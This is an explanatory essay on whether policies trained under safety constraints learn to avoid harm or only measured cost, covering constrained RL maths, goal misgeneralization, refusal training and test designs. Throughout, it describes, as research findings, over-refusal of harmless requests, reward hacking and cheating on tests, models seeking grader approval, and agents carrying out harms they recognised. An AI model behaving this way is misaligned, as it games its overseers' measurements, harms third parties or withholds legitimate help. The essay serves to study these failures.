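# Do policies trained under constraints learn to avoid harm, or only to avoid measured cost?

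## What would it mean for a policy to internalize a constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in some environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A policy that maximizes reward alone may do damage along the way, so developers often add a constraint, for example by penalizing a robot for each collision or marking a language model down for harmful answers. The training process then records a second number, the measured cost. This number is an imperfect measure of harm. A collision sensor registers contacts but may miss a scratch, and a reviewer who scores an answer sees the text but not what a reader later does with it.

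A policy trained under a constraint may learn to avoid the harm itself, or only the situations in which the measure recorded a cost during training. The difference may not show in its behavior while conditions stay as they were in training. It matters when conditions change, such as when a robot is moved to a new building or a chatbot gains the ability to send e-mail and place orders. The question is which features of a situation cause a constrained policy to hold back, and whether the harm itself is one of them.

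### Reward, cost and budget

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out the usual formal model, which they trace to work by Altman from 1999. It starts from a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its performance is the reward it can expect to collect over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

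J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function of the same form as the reward function, and a limit. If J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, the training problem becomes:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost budget. The constraint rules out any policy whose cost exceeds d, however much reward it earns. Policies within the budget are ranked only by reward, so staying further below d does not improve a policy's rank.

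Developers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, and many do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the weakness of this with a collision that costs 100 points: the agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. A budget keeps the goal and the limit apart. (Many algorithms enforce it with the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts its size as training goes on.)

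The budget limits an average, so a policy can meet it in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The average is also taken over the training environment. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Patients respond differently to insulin, and the policy cannot observe these differences directly. The budget provides no guarantee for a patient whose metabolism is out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from what the policy encountered in training.

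The cost function is only what its designers wrote down. In the diabetes simulator, a program computes the cost from a forecast of blood sugar over the next two hours, weighting low sugar more heavily than high and adding a penalty for intervening too often. Kwon and colleagues checked that it agrees with standard clinical measures. The optimization still works on the computed number, so any policy that keeps that number low enough satisfies the constraint, whatever the policy responds to in the world.

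### Refusal training as a constraint

Language models are policies too. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action and harmful language as something to constrain. Most developers try to constrain it through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and comes in two main forms.

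One form of constraint is taught by example. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model further on pairs of prompts and wanted answers, raising the probability that it produces those answers. Some of the pairs join a harmful prompt to a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, show how one such pair is made. The prompt asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, and a model without safety training starts to weigh up traffic and security cameras. A second model criticizes that answer using a set of written principles and revises it. The finished pair joins the original question to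 the revised answer, which calls the theft illegal and unwise and declines to help. This procedure assigns no numerical cost to harm, which affects training only through the choice of examples.

The other form works by reward. A grader, the process that scores a model's behaviour in training or evaluation, marks the model's answers. OpenAI used to reward models according to whether they had refused correctly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's later scheme, in which each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. An answer with a severe violation scores zero on safety and so gets no reward. An answer with a mild violation can still get a higher reward than a perfectly safe one. For example, a mild violation with h = 1 and s = 0.9 gets 0.9, while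 a perfectly safe but half-helpful answer gets 0.5.

Neither form contains a budget d. The developers intend a constraint, since they want as much helpfulness as they can get within a limit on harm, but they train the model only on examples and marks. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. Crowdworkers checked answers against 14 categories of harm and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model and a separate cost model, then trained a language model to maximize expected reward under a limit on expected cost. They would have preferred a limit on every answer, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average, as in robotics. The measured cost in their system is a model's estimate of what crowdworkers would call harmful.

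### A robot, a flower bed and four outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a park where the shortest routes run over flower beds. In training, every bed has a marker, and the robot is penalized each time it crosses a marked bed. The harm is crushed flowers, and the measured cost is the penalty. The marker is a cost cue, an observable feature that accompanied measured cost in training. By the end of training, the robot goes around every marked bed, but it may or may not go around a bed without a marker.

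That depends on which disposition training produced, and at least four fit the robot's clean record. The table shows what each predicts for the robot and for a chat model that has had refusal training and is then given tools for tasks such as sending messages or moving money.

| Disposition | The robot | The chat model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Internalized constraint: avoids the harm itself | Goes round the unmarked bed; drives over a marker lying on bare gravel | Declines the harmful act in text and through tools, however the user words the request |
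| Measured-cost avoidance: avoids the cost cues | Crosses the unmarked bed; makes a detour round the marker on the gravel | Declines requests that resemble the ones graders marked down; carries out the same act when the typical phrases are missing |
| Reward-seeking: acts on beliefs about the grader | Crosses any bed, marked or not, where it expects no charge | Declines where it expects a grader to penalize the act; may go ahead elsewhere |
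| Habit tied to the training setting | Spares beds on its delivery rounds; crosses even marked ones when it has a different job | Declines in conversation; performs the same act by a tool call |

Measured-cost avoidance is easy to produce on a small scale. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) rewarded a small language model for writing recipes without five ingredients, including garlic, butter and sugar. The share of test dishes for which the model left out all five rose from 4% to about 92%. But the model also stopped naming the ingredients when asked what a professional chef would typically use. The share of dishes for which it correctly included at least one of them fell from 93% to 14%. The reward had penalized the words no matter whose cooking they described, and the model learned to suppress them. This shows a policy responding to the form of the penalty,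 but the experiment involved no harm that the model could have learned to avoid.

OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, provides an example closer to real use. When Yuan and colleagues asked it in dry technical language what current, battery and wire length would ignite a firework compound at a distance, it told them. When the prompt opened by bluntly asking how to light the compound, o3 refused to give the same information. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to training that centres on the intent a prompt implies. This is only one pair of prompts, but it fits what cue avoidance predicts.

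Reward-seeking requires more of a policy, because the policy must have something like a model of its own grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning high reward is not enough to qualify. The definition covers a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, as well as one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as escaping modification. A simple robot that has learned to steer away from markers has no beliefs about charges, so the third row of the table applies only to a far more capable machine.

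The move from chat to tool use best illustrates habits tied to a setting. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of the same harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, and missing cues may explain part of the effect. Anthropic's account of training Claude 4 is consistent with this result. The vast majority of its training data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour came from chat and included no agentic tool use. The company now attributes the model's misconduct in staged agentic scenarios largely to gaps in its safety training.

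Real policies may well be mixtures. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a collection of motivations, each active only in certain contexts and some little more than rote patterns, can earn as much reward in training as a single motivation to pursue reward. For example, a robot could respond to petals in daylight and to markers at dusk.

### What the word "internalized" claims

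A policy has internalized a constraint to the extent that the prospect of harm causes it to hold back, even where no one ever measured a cost and no cost cue is present. This definition doesn't require feelings or moral understanding, so a robot that detects plants and steers round them meets it. The essay on behavioural selection similarly treats "motivation" as a model that helps predict what an AI system will do, without claiming that any part of the system is structured like a motive.

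The definition also doesn't require a policy to be able to state the rule. The reward-trained model kept to the rule most of the time, but when Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients that it would avoid and a chef would use, it named an average of 0.07 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

A policy can also internalize a constraint only partly. For example, a robot may avoid roses but still flatten seedlings. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, "not as a global binary trait." In their view, a model may follow rough rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments.

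### Recognizing a harm and avoiding it

A robot may drive over seedlings because its camera cannot tell them from weeds. In that case, we can infer little about its disposition from the crushed plants. If it can tell them apart and drives over the seedlings anyway, a better camera will not fix the problem.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately in computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The danger is apparent only when the two pages are read together. The researchers also showed the same pages to the same models and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned in writing first answered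 "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and on only 9–15% of harmless versions in which one fact differed. As agents, they still carried out 18–51% of the harms, mostly in tasks where they had answered "stop". Without written reasoning, the models judged poorly, answering "stop" on 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also on 38–44% of the harmless ones.

Asking an agent directly about a conflict can make it recognize one it missed during the task, so Zhou and colleagues also read what the agents wrote before they acted. For one model, 81–87% of the harmful runs contained an explicit statement of the conflict before the agent confirmed the booking. These statements may not reveal why the agent acted, but they make it unlikely that the agent was simply unaware of the conflict in those runs.

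A low harm rate can also mislead, because a robot that never leaves its depot crushes no flowers but does no work either. The five proprietary model configurations in the study carried out at most 3.6% of the harms, but three of them finished only 24–66% of the matching harmless tasks. Of the other two, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 78% and carried out none of the harms, and GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest reasoning effort finished 84% and carried out 3.6%.

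## Why can good behaviour in training not settle the question?

Training changes a policy through two measured numbers, reward and cost, so harm affects the result only where it changes one of them. This is easy to see in the Lagrangian method, which turns the cost limit in a CMDP into an adjustable penalty, because the whole calculation takes only a few lines.

### How cost enters the calculation

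The method combines expected reward J_R, expected cost J_C and the budget d into a single quantity:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as a price per unit of cost. The algorithm changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual rule for λ, which applies after each round of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

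Here η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy spends more than d and falls while it spends less.

The policy itself is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. The algorithm shifts them in the direction that raises L fastest, which is the gradient of L. The budget d is a constant, so it drops out:

∇L = ∇J_R − λ∇J_C

In practice the algorithm estimates this gradient from sampled episodes. Leaving out the discount factor, the formula is:

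∇L = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) × (A_R(s,a) − λA_C(s,a)) ]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. The reward advantage A_R is the extra reward that action a brings in state s compared with the policy's average there, and A_C is the same for cost. The update makes the action more likely if the difference in the last brackets is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For any fixed cost weight λ, the policy learns as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where c is the recorded cost. This reward has no separate term for harm, so if an action crushes flowers and the sensor records nothing, the action gets the same update as a harmless one with the same reward.

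Better constraint algorithms do not change this. Belouadah and colleagues wanted policies to get back within budget sooner after a violation, so their algorithm adds an extra amount to λ whenever the policy is over budget, and a larger one where changes to the parameters have little effect on cost. This makes the penalty more responsive, but it still applies to J_C.

### The robot's best score

Take the delivery robot again, and treat each delivery as a single choice. The safe route round a marked flower bed earns 8. The shortcut across it earns 10 and costs 1, and the budget is 0.1. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is 8 + 2p and its expected cost is p, so:

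L = 8 + 2p − λ(p − 0.1)

Training pushes the robot to take the shortcut every time while λ is below 2, because L then grows with p, and never to take it while λ is above 2. At exactly 2, every p gives the same L, and the budget sets how often the robot may take the shortcut. The optimum is 10% of deliveries, for an expected reward of 8.2.

A robot that never crushed a flower would earn 8, so the training objective ranks it below a robot that crushes flowers on one delivery in ten.

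These crossings may come in bursts. Suppose λ starts at zero and the robot responds immediately to its current value. The robot crosses on every delivery, and λ rises by 0.9η per round until it passes 2. The robot then stops crossing, but λ falls by only 0.1η per round, so from then on each round of crossing is followed by about nine rounds without any. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag in real algorithms, which permit violations while λ is too small and become overcautious when it grows too large. Anyone who inspected the robot only during the rounds between bursts would see no crossings.

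Now suppose the robot comes to a bed with the same flowers but no marker, and the training process assigns no cost to crossing it. The shortcut is worth 10 − λ × 0 = 10, and the safe route is worth 8. No value of λ changes that comparison, so a robot that avoids only measured cost always takes the shortcut.

If beds with no measured cost, like this one, occur during training, the robot learns to cross them because it loses 2 points each time it avoids one. If they never occur, training neither encourages nor discourages crossing them.

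Setting the budget to zero fixes only part of this. Costs cannot be negative, so a policy with J_C ≤ 0 never incurs any cost. λ can no longer fall, and it rises until the robot stops crossing marked beds. (A zero budget also violates Belouadah and colleagues' assumption that some policy can stay below the budget by a margin.) But the unmarked shortcut still earns 10 at no recorded cost, so the robot still takes it.

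### Policies with identical training records

In a simpler case, every flower bed in training has a marker, and the training process correctly penalises damage to any of them. A robot that avoids damaging flowers and a robot that avoids markers would then choose the same actions in every training situation.

The probability of an episode depends on the starting state, how the world responds, and the policy's choices in the states it visits. All three are the same for both robots, so they have the same distribution of episodes and the same J_R, J_C and L. More deliveries in the same park would not tell them apart. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well.

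Training still produces one robot or the other, so something besides the score must determine which. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, used a toy model of reinforcement learning to explore one candidate, the policy's starting point. The policy starts with a mixture of three motives. One usually fails at the task. The other two, which Geodesic labels aligned and misaligned, do equally well in training but behave differently out of distribution.

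Geodesic ran the training three times, varying only the initial split between the aligned and misaligned motives. The three training curves were indistinguishable. Only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well out of distribution.

The mechanism is a feedback loop. In this model, the update to a motive is proportional to its advantage times its current probability. Two motives that earn the same reward have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger update. For example, if sparing flowers starts at 6% and avoiding markers at 4%, the first gets an update one and a half times as large. This widens its lead, which makes the next updates even more unequal. Geodesic proved that in an idealized version, with continuous updates and no sampling noise, the ratio between two equally rewarded options keeps growing in favour of whichever started ahead.

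Chance can also decide the outcome. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded actions at the same probability and updated from small samples, some runs settled on one action and some on the other, depending on which the policy happened to try first. Two robots of the same design, trained in the same park, could therefore end up with different dispositions.

Starting with a good disposition offers less protection when the unwanted one scores higher. Geodesic modelled a system that could complete 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full marks on all of them by cheating. When honesty and cheating started out equally common, the system learned to cheat. When cheating started out rare, it first learned to do the tasks honestly, but switched to cheating after enough further training. The robot with uncharged beds in its training park is in a similar position, because it loses reward by sparing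 those beds. Geodesic presents these results as illustrations and says they don't prove that large language models learn in the same way.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same problem using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. The paper replaces reproductive success with reward. In its toy experiment, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action and not on a separate trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. It could not change if no available action displayed it.

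Training can also reinforce avoiding markers, because this behaviour accompanies avoiding penalized beds. It does not directly select for sparing unmarked beds, because the training park has none. A robot may still acquire that disposition as a side effect of learning to recognize flowers.

### When revealing episodes are rare

Most training is more varied than this park. Suppose the robot meets an unmarked bed on 0.1% of deliveries, and training correctly penalises crossing it. With λ still at 5, the marker-avoiding robot takes the shortcut on such a delivery and scores 10 − 5 = 5, while the flower-sparing robot takes the safe route and scores 8. The flower-sparing robot therefore scores 3 points more on that delivery, but only 0.003 points more per delivery on average.

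A difference that small is hard to detect in the overall score. If scores vary between deliveries with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an average over n deliveries is 1/√n. After about 111,000 deliveries, the standard error falls to 0.003, which is as large as the gap itself, and chance often produces gaps of one standard error. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 444,000 deliveries. The cost record doesn't help either, because the marker-avoiding robot's average cost is 0.001, a hundredth of the earlier budget of 0.1.

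Developers who looked at the unmarked deliveries separately would notice the problem after a handful, since the gap there is three standard deviations. But they would first have to know to check whether a marker was present.

Learning can succeed where a comparison of averages fails, because the algorithm computes its updates from individual episodes. If the robot occasionally tries the safe route at an unmarked bed, it scores 3 points more than it would have by crossing, and the update strongly reinforces that choice. A million deliveries include about a thousand unmarked beds, which may be plenty to correct the policy. This requires that the robot try the safe route there often enough, that its network can distinguish flowers from bare ground, and that updates from the other 99.9% of deliveries don't reverse the correction.

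### The coin and the cheese

The best-known demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, as though reaching the end were the goal.

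Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The coin was a source of reward and the robot's flower bed is a source of cost, but in both cases the policy learned to rely on a feature that always accompanied the important thing in training, rather than on the thing itself. Putting the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels, the smallest share the researchers tried, was enough to prevent the failure.

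In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when rare counterexamples are enough. In their example of a mouse in a maze, the true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. In a distinguishing maze, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. Distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the mazes in training and a larger share β in deployment.

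Their first theorem concerns standard training, which looks for the highest average return over a fixed mix of mazes. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC on average. This is because a policy that does everything right in the non-distinguishing mazes can lose at most 1 point in each of the others, which takes at most α from its average return. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. How likely that is depends on factors the theorem leaves out, such as the starting point in Geodesic's model.

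The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a maze is the gap between its return and the best return possible there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary can choose any mix of mazes. A policy within ε of that optimum is also within ε of the best achievable return on the true goal, whatever the mix of mazes in deployment.

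A perfect policy that can observe the whole maze has no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix. A mouse that always runs to the corner is far from this standard, because the adversary can keep putting the cheese elsewhere.

The guarantee holds only if the mazes met in deployment belong to the set from which the adversary chooses, and if developers can train on the distinguishing ones. The policy must also observe the full layout, although a weaker guarantee holds if it doesn't. Training must find a policy close to the minimax optimum. Developers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance, which is a considerable advantage, but they need a reliable reward for the true goal in the distinguishing mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such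 unusual cases.

The robot example shows how much depends on that last assumption. With λ fixed at 5, r − λc is an ordinary reward, so the theorem applies. If training assigns the correct cost to unmarked beds, the marker-avoiding robot has a regret of 3 at each one, and the adversary will keep sending it to such beds until it learns to go around them. If training assigns them no cost, the shortcut is worth 10 and the safe route 8, so the flower-sparing robot is the one with regret, and the adversary will train it to cross. A more thorough search for weaknesses makes this worse, because the search uses the measured score to identify them.

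Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained policies in three simulated grid worlds, varying α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%. In the corner maze, standard training kept producing corner-seeking mice until α reached about 10%. The same was true of a game in which the mouse collects keys to open chests and may learn to gather keys it doesn't need. In a third world, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Distinguishing episodes can therefore correct a policy, but a few percent of them were not always enough within the amount of training the researchers used.

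The methods based on regret did better in most cases. In the corner maze, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest adversary could edit levels as well as replay them, and it used a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. Outside a small simulation, developers can rarely compute the best possible return and have to estimate it from the best return seen so far. With such estimates, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests, where high returns on distinguishing levels are hard to find by chance.

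If training contained no distinguishing levels, an adversary that only replayed levels had none to replay. Editing helped only when the edits could create such levels. Someone must therefore either place unmarked beds in the robot's training park or build a generator that can remove markers, and then penalise the robot correctly for damaging the flowers.

### When might a policy learn to seek reward?

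A language model can also behave well in training by working out what its grader will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that could cheat by hard-coding the answers to its tests, but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. Meinke classes this as reward-seeking without reward hacking, where reward hacking means earning high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Reward hacking also occurs without reward-seeking. In a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game, the policy earned points by steering the boat in circles, although it had no concept of a grader.

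Since the score can be the same either way, theories of when reward-seeking arises have to account for how policies learn. The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* describes a toy model that sorts a language model's attempts at a task into two groups. In one group, the language model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusions. In the other, it relies on skills particular to the task. Each group's average score improves with practice and can eventually become perfect. Training makes the higher-scoring group more common, which gives it more practice.

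In a single training environment, reward-seeking can become dominant over a task-specific skill in two ways. It may score higher from the start and stay ahead because the task-specific skill improves slowly. Or it may start level and improve so fast that it becomes dominant before the task-specific skill can catch up.

Adding environments can favour reward-seeking, because practice at it in one environment carries over to others. If a model trains on programming problems, medical questions and requests for dangerous information, knowing how to handle an empty list helps with the first and little else. Skill at working out what a grader will mark down might help with all three, so the model practises it in all of them. The essay assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage in skill on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skill, in which case more varied training makes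 it more likely to dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. If the essay is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training is also the obvious way to stop a policy from relying on a marker.

The AI safety organization Apollo Research wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They argue that claims about how traits spread have so far rested mostly on qualitative argument, and that such measurements offer a shared way to check them.

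The toy model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, some of which *Physics of RL* itself describes as unrealistic. For example, the model assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. The essay suggests that relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn.

One reader of the essay objected that drives tied to a particular context might bring the best strategies to mind more readily and so improve faster. Another argued that reward-seeking might merely depend on task-specific skill, in which case a model would do better to develop that skill further than to add an extra layer of reasoning. The same reader noted that transfer is not unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also helps with many tasks.

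A more basic objection is that reward can shape a policy without ever becoming its goal. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this case in 2022, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for picking up trash gets better at spotting trash, approaching it and grabbing it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats an example of the result, a pattern that triggers a grabbing movement when trash appears near the centre of the robot's view. That pattern does not refer to reward. A computation that does refer to reward can grow stronger only if it is already active and contributes to actions that earn reward.

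*Physics of RL* accepts much of this. It notes that even after unlimited training, a policy could in principle memorize a good action for every training situation and never represent reward. The disagreement is therefore about whether thoughts about the grader occur early enough, and help enough, for training to reinforce them. Such thoughts seem more likely in language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning, than in simple robots. So far the measurements differ between models. Højmark and colleagues found signs of growing reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

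Even if Turner is right, constrained policies may not internalize their constraints. Penalties for crossing marked flower beds could strengthen a computation that responds to flowers or one that responds to markers, and neither needs a concept of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possibilities, arguing that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, so a test designed to detect only that motive could miss the others.

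The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose a remedy. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, considers a proposal to remove general information about grading from what models learn, so that they think about grading less. Puria suggests that models may currently satisfy automated graders to the letter but pay more attention to what people mean, because they can tell the two settings apart. A model that knew less about automated graders might keep the rewarded habit of following instructions to the letter and apply it to people too. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but argues that researchers can't yet predict which motive such a change would strengthen.

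## How can one test what a constrained policy has learned?

A useful test puts the policy in a situation where the candidate dispositions would produce different behaviour. To do this, the tester has to separate the harm from the cue that accompanied it in training. Testing the delivery robot on additional marked flower beds would not separate them.

### Crossing harm with its cue

The basic design has four kinds of episode: flowers with a marker, flowers without one, a marker on bare gravel, and bare gravel alone. The length of the shortcut and everything else that might affect the robot's choice of route stay the same. The tester counts how often the robot takes the safe route in each case. Learning is switched off so that the robot cannot pick up new habits from the test.

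Here is an invented example, with 200 episodes of each kind. The figures show how often the robot takes the safe route.

| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98% | 35% |
| No flowers | 90% | 5% |

Flowers raise avoidance by 8 points with a marker (98 − 90) and by 30 points without one (35 − 5), an average of 19 points. The marker raises avoidance by 63 points with flowers (98 − 35) and by 85 points without them (90 − 5), an average of 74 points. This robot responds mostly to markers, but flowers also have some effect.

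Chance explains little of this. The standard error of a proportion p over n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.4 percentage points for the 35%. Each average effect combines all four cells and has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

These figures assume that the episodes are independent. If all 200 used the same flower bed, they would mainly show how the robot treats that bed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) addressed this problem in *Principled Under Pressure*, a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgments, by writing 248 different scenarios and posing each one 32 times. The study calculated its margins of error by resampling both the scenarios and the answers.

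The 19-point average understates the effect flowers can have, because the robot already avoids 90% of the gravel patches when a marker is present, so flowers could add at most 10 points there. The 30-point effect in the right-hand column matters more, because an internalized constraint has to hold where there is no cue. But the underlying 35% avoidance rate for unmarked beds is ambiguous. It could come from a robot that spares any unmarked bed about a third of the time, or from one that always spares roses and usually flattens seedlings. The tester has to look at the results bed by bed to tell which.

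### Correcting for harms the policy misses

The robot may also cross unmarked beds because it does not see the flowers. Suppose a separate check shows that it misses them in 40% of the unmarked beds, and that it treats those beds like bare gravel, avoiding them 5% of the time. If a is the share that it avoids among the beds it recognizes, then:

0.35 = 0.6a + 0.4 × 0.05

This gives a = 0.55, so the robot avoids about 55% of the harms it recognizes. That is better than 35% but far below the 98% it manages at marked beds. A perfect camera would therefore raise the robot's avoidance to about 55%, assuming the robot treated the newly visible flowers like the rest.

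The correction depends heavily on the recognition rate. If the robot recognized every bed, a, the share of recognized beds it avoided, would be 35%. If it recognized only 32% of the beds, the same overall result would mean that it avoided every bed it recognized.

Recognition is hard to measure because a policy may recognize a harm when asked about it but miss it during another task. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language models chose memes in a simulated market. When they judged 92 memes outside the market, they called 88% harmful. Inside the market and under pressure, they acknowledged harm for only 53% of the same memes. If the robot's recognition rate were 88%, it would be avoiding about 39% of the harms it recognized, and at 53% it would be avoiding about 61%. The lower rate may be too low, since a model can notice a harm without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Reporting the result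 under both rates is safer than choosing one.

### Cues without harm

Refusal training provides a real version of the marker on gravel. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful requests they used in training while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for how to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

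A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After refusal training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the harmless ones. When the training objective gave harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones, the model refused 71%. Xue and colleagues then reworded the harmless requests to look less and less like the training data, and the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45%, as one would expect if wording triggers the refusals.

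The bare-gravel cell matters here too. In another comparison, the researchers combined refusal training with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, and the same model went from refusing no grade-school maths problems to refusing 96% of them. A tester who tried only requests about filing cabinets might have concluded that the model refused them because of their topic.

Some apparent cases of a cue without harm are open to dispute. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that decline to help users get around rules that do not deserve enforcement, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Whether these requests are harmless depends on a moral judgment about the rule. A cleaner test would use cases where nobody would see any harm.

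Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested language-model agents on the same problems with and without a cue. They trained the agents on factual questions, where a web search helps, and on maths problems, where running code helps. The factual questions carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. When the researchers added the tag to one set of maths problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% without it. The experiment involved no harm, but it shows how reinforcement learning can tie behaviour to an irrelevant feature.

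Its answers were almost as accurate with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking only the answers would barely have revealed the habit.

### Making harm and cue compete

In the four-cell design, the robot can avoid both flowers and markers. A harder test gives it only two routes through the park, one over unmarked flowers and the other over a marker on gravel. The robot should cross the marker if it has learned to spare flowers, or the flowers if it has learned to avoid markers.

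Reblitz-Richardson built a comparable test for language models, using 264 scenarios. In each, a written rule requires approval before anyone acts, but waiting would cause a loss to an absent third party. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. A scenario could enter the set only if two language models from different companies agreed on which action was more harmful and which followed the rule.

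OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b broke the rule to prevent the loss in 54% of scenarios when it had to answer immediately, but in only 25% after reasoning. In 44 scenarios, reasoning made it switch directly between breaking the rule and following it, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. Reasoning had almost the same effect in the study's main set of scenarios, where 74 of 76 such switches were to following the rule. In that set, following the rule was nearly always the less harmful option too, so the main set alone would have made it look as if reasoning steered the model away from harm.

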